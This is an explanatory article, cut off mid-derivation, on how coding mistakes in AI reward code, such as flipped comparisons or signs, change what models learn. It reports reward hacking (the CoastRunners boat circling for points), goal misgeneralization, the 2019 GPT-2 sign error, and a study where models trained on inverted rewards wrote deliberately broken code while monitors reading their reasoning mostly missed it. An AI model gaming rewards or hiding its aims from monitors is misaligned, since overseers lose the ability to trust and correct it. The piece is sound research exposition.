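# Specification errors in AI training code: how small coding mistakes change what a system learns, and how they are caught

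## What is a specification error in training code?

A specification error in training code is a programming mistake that trains an AI system towards something its developers did not choose. Take a model that is learning to write computer programs. Its developers run a set of tests on each program it writes, and one line of code turns the result into a score:

```python
reward = 1.0 if tests_passed == tests_total else 0.0
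```

Here is the same line with the comparison reversed:

```python
reward = 1.0 if tests_passed != tests_total else 0.0
```

If the line uses `!=` instead of `==`, it trains the model to write programs that fail at least one test rather than programs that pass every test.

Neither line crashes or prints a warning, and the rest of the training software handles the ones and zeros the same way whichever line produced them. Scoring by tests is also an ordinary way to train coding models. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) examines environments in which each task is based on a fault that was reported and fixed in a public repository. The model starts from the unfixed code, and its reward comes from hidden tests that fail on that code and pass once the fault is gone.

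### The training loop

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. Training means repeatedly adjusting these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides training into pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples, and post-training, in which developers refine the model for particular uses.

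In supervised learning, every training example includes the right answer. The code compares the model's prediction with that answer and computes a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. A common loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the right answer. It is about 1.39 when *p* is 0.25, about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, and zero when *p* is 1. A routine called an optimiser then changes the model's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

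In reinforcement learning, the model tries something rather than copying a given answer. The code returns a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward behaviour more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. For language models, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes between reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as maths and programming where correctness matters.

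One round of reinforcement learning on a language model typically runs like this:

1. The model receives a task and writes several outputs. Researchers call the model in this role the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability.
2. A grader scores each output, and the score becomes the reward. The grader can be a short program like the line above, or a second model that has learned to predict human ratings. A grader that checks correctness also goes by the name of verifier.
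3. The code subtracts a baseline from each reward, often the average reward of the group. The difference is the advantage, which measures how much better or worse an output did than the baseline.
4. The optimiser changes the weights so that outputs with a positive advantage become more likely and outputs with a negative advantage become less likely. The next round starts from the changed model.

In symbols, let the policy π with weights θ write outputs *y*₁ to *y*ₙ for a task *x*, and let *r*ᵢ be the reward of output *y*ᵢ. A simple version of the advantage and the update is

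$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

The gradient term ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the weights to make *y*ᵢ more likely. The advantage decides whether the weights move that way or the opposite way, and how far; η, the learning rate, scales the whole step. Suppose the model writes eight programs and three of them pass all their tests. The average reward is 0.375, so each passing program has an advantage of +0.625 and each failing one −0.375. (Reversing the comparison in the grader gives the same numbers with their signs exchanged.)

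Developers often add a KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler. It is a cost for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually a copy of the model from before this stage of training. With the penalty, training pushes up

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the KL term is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and β sets the price. The penalty discourages the policy from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. It carries no information about whether the reward itself is right.

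### Where the plan and the code can part

A specification error is a coding mistake that makes the implemented objective differ from the intended objective. The intended objective is what the developers want to train the system towards, and the implemented objective is what the training code actually rewards or penalises. A mistake affects the model only if it changes the rewards or penalties given during training, so a faulty branch in a grader has no effect if no training example reaches it.

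The two objectives can separate at any stage that handles the training signal.

| Point in the loop | What the code should do | A mistake that changes the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Data and labels | Pair each example with its correct answer or rating | The code swaps two columns, so "preferred" sits on the worse answer |
| Grader | Give high scores to good outputs | A programmer types `!=` for `==` |
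| Combination of reward terms | Add several scores and penalties in chosen proportions | The code adds a penalty where it should subtract it |
| Loss | Turn rewards or errors into one number for the optimiser to lower | A minus sign goes missing |
| Update | Apply the loss to the model's own outputs | The code applies it to the wrong part of the text |
| Logging | Record what training rewards | The chart shows one score while training uses another |

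The row on reward terms reflects the practice of combining several terms in one reward function. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent whose reward function can include human feedback and a written constitution meant to enforce helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, among other elements. Each term has its own sign and scale. The risk in the loss row arises because most optimisers minimise a number by convention, while reinforcement learning aims to maximise one, so the code has to flip the sign exactly once.

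Logging differs from the other items on the list because a wrong chart does not by itself change the model's weights, but it matters when developers act on it. For example, if the log reverses the scores and developers keep the saved copy of the model with the best logged score, they keep the worst copy.

Small errors of this kind are easy to construct. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) describes several that its researchers deliberately planted in training code or environments. In a game where an agent collects treasure, they cut the reward for a large treasure from 10 to 1.5, so it made sense for the agent to stay near the small treasures instead of walking the long way to the large one. In a simulated data centre, they made a temperature sensor read 5°C too high, which corrupted the agent's observations but left the reward unchanged.

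*LEGO-RL* (2026), a report on training coding agents, lists unplanned faults that its developers encountered, some of which had nothing to do with what the agent did. In one, the grader applied the reference patch, the known correct fix, before scoring, so the tests could pass whatever the agent had written. The developers reported an incidence of 2.5 percent for this fault before they added defences. In another, the repository had not built completely. They chose to report this explicitly as a setup failure, because a reward of zero would have penalised the agent for a fault in the environment.

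### Bugs that only slow or break learning

Many bugs in training code don't change the objective. If a programmer sets the learning rate a thousand times too low, the model learns almost nothing, but the grader still ranks good outputs above bad ones. A specification error makes the objective itself wrong, though the code that trains the model on it may still work correctly. The sign error at OpenAI in 2019, for instance, produced fluent text of the kind that training was meant to discourage. A fault in the learning process would more likely have produced gibberish or no change at all.

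An agent's behaviour does not always show which kind of bug the code has. Jueng (2026) shows this in *Q-Learning Lab* with a teaching tool in which an agent moves around a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in one corner, earns 10 points for reaching the opposite corner, loses 10 for falling into either of two pits, and loses 0.1 for each step. It uses Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how much future reward to expect from each move in each square. The grid is small enough that Jueng could also calculate the best possible policy exactly and compare it with what the agent learned.

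When Jueng changed the pit's reward from −10 to +5, the agent ended in a pit in all ten runs, even though the best policy was still to go to the goal. With later rewards discounted, the calculated value from the start was 6.38 for the goal and about 4.0 for a pit. The pits were closer, and falling into one ended the episode before the agent had found anything better. When Jueng set the pit's reward to +20, the agent again ended in a pit in all ten runs, but this time a pit was the best choice, with a value of 16.86. A pit becomes the best choice when its reward exceeds 7.774. Jueng did not test the simplest mistake, dropping the minus sign from the default penalty of −10, but the resulting +10 is above that threshold, so the best policy would be to walk into the nearest pit.

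Jueng counts only the +20 case as a misspecified reward and calls the +5 case a failure of exploration. That is right if the best policy identifies an objective. But the distinction is a little too simple for someone looking for a bug, since in both cases changing one number set off the bad behaviour, and changing it back would be the natural repair. Nobody can calculate the best possible policy for a large language model, so the distinction can't be checked there as it can on 25 squares.

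### Objectives coded as planned but badly chosen

The best-known example of a bad objective involves no coding mistake. OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race.

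The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Its score averaged 20 percent higher than that of human players, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track.

OpenAI's code for CoastRunners rewarded the score, as planned, so a reviewer comparing the code with the plan would have found no discrepancy. Fixing CoastRunners requires a better plan, whereas fixing the `!=` error requires making the code follow the plan it was written to implement. A programmer who has never seen the game can spot a reversed comparison, but foreseeing the problem in the lagoon requires knowing where the targets are and how fast they come back.

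Writers on AI alignment (making AI systems do what their designers intend) often use "misspecification" for failures like the one in CoastRunners, but the term's scope varies. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) count the choice of training environment and any auxiliary rewards as part of the specification, along with the main reward. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article about legal rules that borrows the concept, applies it whenever a system's behaviour departs from what its creators wanted. Coding mistakes fit the wider definitions, but writers seldom discuss them separately. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) mention "implementation errors" in their definition of accidents in machine learning, but their agenda covers five other problems, such as side effects and reward hacking (gaining reward through behaviour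 the designers did not want).

### Unintended goals from a correct reward

A system can also go wrong when both the plan and the code are right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at first. It earned positive reward for each correct sphere and negative reward for each wrong one. During training it shared the world with an expert bot that took the correct route, and it learned to follow the bot. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong route. The agent followed that bot too, steering skilfully round obstacles as it accumulated negative rewards that it could observe.

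The reward code was correct, but in training, "visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow the other bot" required the same behaviour, so the rewards could not separate them. Shah and colleagues reserve the term goal misgeneralization for cases like this, in which the system keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. When they turned the same agent's view upside down at test time, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they class as a loss of capability.

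*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a simpler case in which an agent is rewarded if and only if it collects a coin, but learns to run to the end of the level because the two coincided during training. The paper adds that a system can have both a flawed objective and a misgeneralised goal.

### Cases on the border

These distinctions hold for clear cases but are harder to apply to borderline ones. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a coding mistake in the simulator's physics. Even if the reward for moving forward is exactly what its author planned, the bug changes which behaviour earns it. Dharna and colleagues sort such cases into flaws in the reward and flaws in the environment, but concede that the line between them is fuzzy because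 the reward and environment together define the task.

An error in the discount factor, which sets how much weight later rewards get, is similarly hard to classify. When Jueng set the factor to zero, the agent considered only the reward for its next step and never solved the grid. One can equally call this a broken learner, because the agent no longer learns the way to the goal, or a changed objective, because the code now gives later rewards no weight.

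A coding mistake can even produce a misgeneralised goal. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it, with shields available for protection. One version trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. When tested on 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone, and did so more than a version trained on 200-step episodes. The researchers chose the short episodes deliberately. If a programmer had typed 25 instead of 200 by accident, the agent would have learned the same tendency to collect unneeded shields, even though every reward in training was correct.

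## What does a system learn when a comparison or a sign is flipped?

Python has six operators for comparing two numbers, and all six run without complaint in a line of reward code. Take the coding grader again, this time written so that a program earns the reward if the share of tests it passed is at least 1.0:

```python
share = tests_passed / tests_total
reward = 1.0 if share >= 1.0 else 0.0
```

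The line counts a program as correct when it passes every test. No program can pass more than all of its tests, so `>=` rewards only a perfect score. The table shows what the line rewards if a programmer types a different operator.

| Operator | When the condition holds | Reward for a correct program | Reward for a wrong program | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `>=` | Every test passes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
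| `==` | Every test passes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| `>` | Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `<=` | Always | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `<` | At least one test fails | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| `!=` | At least one test fails | 0 | 1 | −1 |

J measures how well a grader separates correct outputs from wrong ones. It equals one minus the false-positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that the grader accepts) minus the false-negative rate (the share of correct outputs that it rejects). With `<=`, the grader accepts everything, so the false-positive rate is 1, the false-negative rate is 0, and J is 0. With `<`, it accepts every wrong output and rejects every correct one, so both rates are 1 and J is −1.

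Changing `>=` to `<=` makes this grader accept every program, because correct programs score exactly at the threshold and all others score below it. To reverse every verdict, the programmer would have to write `<` instead of `>=`, type `!=` for `==`, or swap the 1.0 and the 0.0. With a pass mark of 0.8, changing `>=` to `<=` would reverse the verdict on every program except those that passed exactly 80 percent of their tests.

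### Why J = 0 stops learning and J = −1 reverses it

Let *t* be 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, and let *r* be the reward that the grader gives. A wrong output earns, on average, the false-positive rate (FP). A correct output earns one minus the false-negative rate (FN). One line covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid t] = \mathrm{FP} + (1 - \mathrm{FP} - \mathrm{FN})\,t = \mathrm{FP} + J\,t.$$

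*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) uses this equation to organise a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers. The first term is the same for every output, so subtracting the group's average reward removes it and leaves only the truth multiplied by J. For the `<` grader, the equation gives 1 − *t*. A stray minus sign in front of a correct reward gives −*t*. These rewards differ only by a constant, which the subtraction removes, so a flipped comparison and a flipped sign train the model identically.

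The equation assumes that the grader's mistakes depend only on whether the output is right. It does not cover errors that a policy can learn to trigger, such as a grader that accepts any program containing a certain phrase.

The effect on a single group of outputs is easy to calculate. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, takes the advantage as defined earlier and divides it by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

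$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

In the earlier group of eight programs, three of them correct, the standard deviation is about 0.484, so under `>=` each correct program has an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. Under `<` the standard deviation is the same, but the advantages become −1.29 and +0.77, so the update points in the opposite direction.

Under `>` or `<=`, all eight rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the reward does not move the weights. (GRPO code adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The same thing can happen to part of the training data. As *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) points out, a verifier that rejects every answer from one domain gives the model no useful signal there, and training on that domain can at best plateau. A grader that passes or fails each output at random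 also has a J of 0, but its rewards vary within a group, so the weights do move, in random directions that cancel on average.

We can work out the effect of repeated updates by hand for a policy with two possible answers, one right and one wrong. A single weight *z* sets the probability of the right answer, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). If *p* starts at 0.3, *z* starts at about −0.847. With the correct grader, the expected reward is *p*, and its slope with respect to *z* is *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.21. One exact gradient step with a learning rate of 1, leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, raises *z* to −0.637 and *p* to about 0.35. With the reversed grader, the slope is −0.21, so the same step lowers *z* to −1.057 and *p* to about 0.26.

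After ten such steps, the correctly trained policy is right about 80 percent of the time and the reversed one about 9 percent. The reversed policy changes less because it started out wrong most of the time, and steps shrink as *p* approaches 0 or 1. A policy that started at 70 percent would fall further, to 20 percent after ten reversed steps.

### Rewards that are only partly reversed

A bug may reverse some rewards but not others, for instance if it is in a branch of the code that handles only certain tasks. If a fraction ε of verdicts flips at random, both error rates equal ε and J is 1 − 2ε. J is therefore 0.8 when 10 percent of verdicts flip, 0.2 when 40 percent flip, and 0 when half flip. In the two-answer example, flipping a quarter of the rewards halves the average step, so the first step takes the policy from 30 percent to about 32 percent instead of 35.

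Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies over a whole training run. They treat a language model as choosing among a few recurring ways of solving a task, some right and some wrong, and follow its average behaviour under GRPO while ignoring the chance variation that comes from sampling (a mean-field model, in the language of physics). If *w* is the probability of a wrong answer, η the learning rate and *s*(*w*) the standard deviation of the rewards, then in the simplest case

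$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{s(w)}\,w^2(1-w)^2.$$

Apart from the minus sign in front and J itself, everything on the right is positive or zero, so the sign of J decides the direction. When J is positive, wrong answers die out. When it is zero, nothing changes on average, and when it is negative, wrong answers take over. The size of J affects only the speed. By their estimate, training with J at 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect grader, but ends in the same place. Because of the factor *w*²(1 − *w*)², nothing changes on a task where the model is always right or always wrong, so a reversed grader can only amplify failures that the model already produces occasionally.

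To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems. They treated each problem's test results as the ground truth and corrupted them at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run, with eight outputs per problem and no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

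| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The boundary matches the theory, but the speed of the decline below it is harder to reconcile with the equation. A J of −0.1 is a weak signal, yet the model lost 12.6 points, while training with a perfect grader gained it only 8.0. Rad and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the model's outputs grew past the length limit as it got worse, and the training software gave cut-off outputs a reward of zero. This would have added false negatives and pushed the real J below its nominal value. They tested nothing lower than −0.1, so the experiment did not measure the effect of a fully reversed grader.

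The two rows at 0.3 differ because of the standard deviation in the equation. At the model's starting accuracy, a grader that rejects 70 percent of correct programs and accepts no wrong ones hands out few rewards, with a standard deviation of about 0.19. The grader that accepts 70 percent of wrong programs has one of about 0.44, so it should teach less than half as fast at the outset. (Rad and colleagues connect the gap to their formulas for late training instead, but those favour the grader with no false negatives, which is the one that did worse.)

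Larger models have improved at mathematics even with far more corrupted rewards. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems with PPO, an older relative of GRPO that uses a second network to estimate the baseline, and again without a KL penalty. They flipped rewards by question, so all four of the model's answers to a flipped question received the wrong reward. With accurate rewards, the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from about 5 percent to a peak of 75.85 percent. With 40 percent of questions flipped, it still peaked at 72.02 percent. Lv and colleagues describe training as collapsing at 50 percent, while Gupta and Joshi interpret the same result as a failure to learn, which is what J = 0 predicts.

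Another run by Lv and colleagues makes it hard to tell how strongly the 72 percent supports "rate, not fate". In that run, they didn't check answers at all. They rewarded the model for using phrases such as "First I need to" and penalized repetition. The score peaked at 70.21 percent, then declined as the model began to reason at such length that it ran out of room to answer. Lv and colleagues conclude that the model already knew most of the mathematics and that training mostly drew out useful habits of reasoning, which wrong answers can also contain. Qwen models can even gain on such benchmarks under random rewards. A high score with 40 percent of the rewards flipped therefore need not mean that the model learned from the signal that remained.

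Other models tolerate fewer flipped rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the same experiments, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent of questions had flipped rewards, although J was still 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to weak reasoning, since the model did poorly even with accurate rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) gives a narrower explanation, that tolerance depends on how well a model already handles the particular kind of task. On tasks they already handled well, both models in that study improved even with random rewards.

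The results of a smaller test, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), fall between these extremes. The paper trained a model of about one billion weights with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and compared runs after 60 steps on 1,024 questions. Accuracy was 51.7 percent with exact rewards and 51.6 percent with a tenth of them flipped, a difference of one question. Two runs with 30 percent flipped reached 48.1 and 50.1 percent. The losses are small, but one or two runs per setting are too few to show exactly how accuracy changes as more rewards are flipped.

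Researchers also disagree about whether it is worse to flip single outputs or the whole group of outputs for a question. Lv and colleagues argue that flipping single outputs only makes correct rewards sparser. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye that found single-output flips more harmful. Flipping 10 percent of individual outputs lowered results by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15 percent of whole groups left the best result within 2 points of a clean run.

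All these flips were random, which is the more serious limitation for someone worried about bugs. A model can't predict which questions will have reversed rewards, so the best it can do is follow the majority. A bug that reversed the reward on every geometry question and no others would give the model a pattern to learn. The model could become worse at geometry and better at everything else, while J averaged over the whole dataset stayed well above zero.

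Wrong answer keys are another exception to the sign rule. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), researchers replaced the correct answer to some questions with the model's own most common wrong answer. On those questions the grader rejects every correct output and accepts some wrong ones, so J is below zero. Qwen models still generalised to new problems when almost all the training answers were corrupted. Llama models often earned high training rewards but did worse on new data, which suggests they had fitted the wrong answers.

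#### Reversed preference pairs

Nearly the same arithmetic applies to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses, one marked as better, without a separate reward. *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (2026) proves that at the start of DPO training, swapping the two responses in a pair produces exactly the negative of the correct update. If a fraction ρ of otherwise identical pairs is reversed at random, the average update is again multiplied by 1 − 2ρ.

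DPO gives less weight to pairs that the model already ranks as labelled and more to pairs that it ranks the other way. A minority of swapped pairs can therefore gain influence as the model learns from the correctly labelled majority. Once the model favours the better response by a margin Δ, a reversed pair gets e^(βΔ) times the weight of the same pair with the right label, where β is a constant that the developers set. When βΔ is 1, the ratio is about 2.7.

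#### Ordinary grader faults

A weak test suite is a much milder fault than any of the reversed operators. One mistyped comparison takes J from 1 to −1. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models with test suites that accept too much but still separate right from wrong on average, which keeps J well above zero. The leaks led to rewards for 8.82 percent of outputs, and close to half of those had real bugs, but wrong programs did not become more common during training.

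### Reversing the whole objective or one term of it

So far the reward has had a single term. When the reward is a sum of several terms, a sign error can reverse the whole sum or just one term, and the two mistakes train different behaviour.

Suppose the intended reward is 1 point for a correct program minus 0.01 for each line of code, to discourage padding. Here are the rewards for four programs under the intended formula and under three sign errors.

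| Program | Intended | Whole sum reversed | Length term reversed | Correctness term reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 20 lines | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Correct, 60 lines | 0.4 | −0.4 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| Wrong, 10 lines | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Wrong, 90 lines | −0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 |

A different program scores highest in each column. The intended reward favours the short correct program, and reversing the whole sum favours the long wrong one. If only the length term changes sign, the model learns to write correct but padded code, which developers might mistake for a quirk of style. If only the correctness term changes sign, the model learns to write short programs that fail.

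The relative size of the terms also matters. Correctness adds at most 1 point, but the formula doesn't limit length, so with the length term reversed, a wrong program of 200 lines scores 2.0 and beats the correct one of 60 lines. The length penalty might have had little effect with the right sign, because programs can only be shortened so far, but it can dominate the reward when its sign is flipped. The result is different when the reward is flipped but a KL penalty keeps its proper sign, as happened at OpenAI in 2019.

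Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Zhou and colleagues in which a judge model scored open-ended answers against a rubric, a list of criteria. Negating the rubrics lowered scores from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving out criteria caused a gradual decline. Gupta and Joshi liken the reversed rubrics to a J below zero and the incomplete ones to a J that is smaller but still positive.

The same distinction is useful outside model training. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking the mathematical models that language models write for optimisation software, which finds the cheapest schedule or the best allocation of stock. The system checks separately whether the objective points in the right direction and whether it combines the right terms. It also compares each mathematical model's structure with the problem description instead of relying on the final number. This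 matters because, for some of the language models evaluated, up to 31.1 percent of the solutions with the correct optimal value still contained a structural error. A single reversed term could go unnoticed in the same way if it didn't affect the result on the test case.

### Coding models trained on an inverted reward

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open language models on deliberately inverted rewards. The models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. For each task, the researchers trained one copy on the intended reward and another on the inverted one, using the same prompts, and ran every setting with three random seeds.

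The coding task used problems from LeetCode, a practice site for programmers, with ten tests each. The intended reward was 1 for passing all ten tests, and the inverted reward was 1 for passing at least one but not all. The inverted reward differs from the `<` grader only in giving nothing to a program that fails every test. The false-negative rate is still 1, so J equals minus the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong programs that pass at least one test.

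After 800 training steps, 67 percent of the programs written by gpt-oss-20b passed some tests and failed others, as did 61 percent of those written by gpt-oss-120b and 59 percent of those written by Nemotron. For copies trained on the intended reward, the figure was 11 to 15 percent, which reflects ordinary mistakes. The models had learned to write partly broken code even though the prompts asked for a working solution throughout.

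Another of their tasks is an exact operator flip. The prompt asked for at most *N* words, but the code rewarded responses of more than *N* because `<=` was changed to `>`. After 120 steps, all three models exceeded the limit every time, while the correctly trained copies never did. Some responses reached three times the limit. This result may differ from the coding result because writing too many words is easier for a model than writing a program that fails some tests and not others.

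Yan and Hewitt also looked at the models' chains of thought, the reasoning models write before answering. The training code scored only the final output. On the length task, models reasoned mainly about how to stay within the word limit and then exceeded it. On the coding task, the reasoning of the two gpt-oss models sometimes included a draft of the faulty program, but in some runs it shrank to short phrases such as "Output code".

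A second language model monitored the first by reading the task and the reasoning, but not the final output, and judging whether the first model was pursuing the stated task. Across all three tasks, it flagged only 18 percent of the outputs that earned the wrong reward, so a developer who read the reasoning would usually not have found out what the reward code was doing. On coding, the monitor's success with the gpt-oss models varied widely between random seeds, depending on whether the reasoning contained a draft to check, and its success with Nemotron was close to zero.

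The training records were more informative. Yan and Hewitt gave another language model some outputs with their rewards, without telling it what the reward was meant to be, and asked it to describe what the reward favoured. In one description for the coding task, it called the reward function "effectively inverted relative to the stated intent". Yan and Hewitt then trained the original models again, adding the description to the prompt for half of the sampled outputs. They left it out when computing the update, so that the models would learn to state the objective in their reasoning unprompted. The retrained coding models wrote sentences such as "We need to produce buggy solution", and across all tasks the monitor's detection rate rose from 18 to 85 percent. The coding models still produced faulty code at about the same rate as before, 55 to 66 percent. The monitor also raised more false alarms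 about models trained on the correct reward, most of all on a third task, in which models compared two responses that people had rated equally good.

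## How did a sign error at OpenAI in 2019 produce fluent text of the worst kind?

In 2019 a team at OpenAI trained the company's language model, GPT-2, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. In one run the model learned to write sexually explicit text instead, however innocent the starting passage. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the incident in one paragraph near the end and traces it to a reversed sign in the code. OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), has almost the same paragraph.

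### The task and the rule about explicit text

The policy was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights. It read an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens (words and word fragments) and wrote 24 more. Labellers hired through Scale AI saw each excerpt with four continuations and picked the best. The team used these picks to train the grader, a second network known as a reward model. They scaled its scores so that the original model's continuations averaged 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The policy then trained on two million continuations.

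Labellers had written instructions to choose the most positive and happy continuation. They also had to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content "as strongly negative" and never choose it, even if it was cheerful. Because this rule made explicit text a worse answer than sad text, the reversed run produced explicit text rather than just gloomy stories.

A refactor, which is a reorganisation of code that is supposed to leave its behaviour unchanged, introduced the mistake into code that was still new. According to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a retrospective by someone who worked on the project's early prototype, the team had to build a lot of infrastructure while OpenAI was still developing GPT-2. Ziegler and colleagues complain elsewhere in the paper that a bug in any one part of their system would break the whole training process. But the sign error did not stop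 the run, and the researchers, who were asleep while the model trained, discovered the problem only after training had finished.

### Why a second flip rescued the grammar

According to Ziegler and colleagues, a model trained with "the reward" reversed normally ends up writing incoherently, and this one didn't because the bug had reversed the KL penalty as well. This explanation seems backwards at first, because the KL penalty is the part of the objective that keeps the text natural. Flipping it should cause gibberish, but here it apparently prevented it.

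Training pushes up the quantity *R* = *r* − β KL. Here *r* is the reward model's score, and KL is the KL divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own outputs, where π is the policy and π_ref is the original model. Each of the two terms can have the right or wrong sign, which makes four combinations.

| Sign of the score | Sign of the KL term | What training pushes up | What it favours |
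|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | *r* − β KL | Natural text that labellers like |
| Right | Wrong | *r* + β KL | Text that the original model would almost never write |
| Wrong | Wrong | −*r* + β KL | Text that the original model would almost never write |
| Wrong | Right | −*r* − β KL | Natural text that labellers dislike |

The explanation makes sense if "the reward" means all of *R*, penalty included. Negating *R* gives −*r* + β KL, which pays the policy for leaving natural language, hence the gibberish. A further flip on the KL term alone turns this into −*r* − β KL. The KL term has now changed sign twice and is back where it started, while the score has changed sign once. (Reversing the score and touching nothing else would have had the same effect.)

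Once the KL term has the wrong sign, the sign of the score hardly matters. If the policy learns to write 24 tokens that each have a probability of about one in three million under the original model, each token adds about 15 to the KL divergence, for a total of 360. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a detailed reproduction of OpenAI's released code, gives a starting β of 0.15 for this task. At that value, the flipped KL term would add about 54 points to the reward for this nonsense, while the reward model's scores typically differ by around 1.

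Removing the KL penalty is enough to ruin the text. When Ziegler and colleagues did this with the correct reward, in a version of the task where an automatic classifier stood in for the labellers, they got strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". A reversed penalty should be worse, and the way the team set β would have added to the damage. In some experiments they raised β during training, by up to 2 percent per update, whenever the policy had drifted further than they wanted. With the wrong sign on the KL term, drifting raises β and a higher β rewards drifting more. At 2 percent per update, β doubles in about 35 updates. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes a later return to small fixed values of β, and many recipes for training on verifiable rewards now leave the KL term out.

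How could a single bug flip one term once and the other twice? Here is an invented example:

```python
sign = 1.0                        # a refactor turns this into -1.0
penalty = sign * beta * kl
total = sign * (score - penalty)
```

When `sign` is 1, the total is score − β KL, as intended. Setting `sign` to −1 makes the penalty negative, so subtracting it gives score + β KL, and the outer multiplication then turns this into −score − β KL. The score changes sign but the KL term does not, because `sign` multiplies the score once and the KL term twice.

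This account of the double flip is a reconstruction, because neither the paper nor the blog post shows the faulty lines, and other edits could have had the same result. The final objective is much more certain than the edits that produced it. The text stayed fluent and its content was what labellers had been told to reject, and of the four sign combinations, only −*r* − β KL favours both.

Published descriptions of this method also contain sign errors. Ziegler and colleagues omit the minus sign from their formula for the reward model's loss, so minimising it as written would train the reward model to give the labellers' choice the lowest score of the four options. Hugging Face's write-up adds the KL term, `beta * kl`, to the score, although the surrounding text calls it a penalty. Both errors appear to be confined to the write-ups, since the published models did what labellers wanted and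 the reproduction closely matched OpenAI's learning curves.

### How one percent becomes 88 percent

The pull towards natural text explains the grammar. It doesn't yet explain how the model came to write *only* explicit text, which GPT-2 presumably produced rarely when continuing an innocent scene from a novel. For that we need the policy that the objective favours most. With the correct signs, it is

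$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

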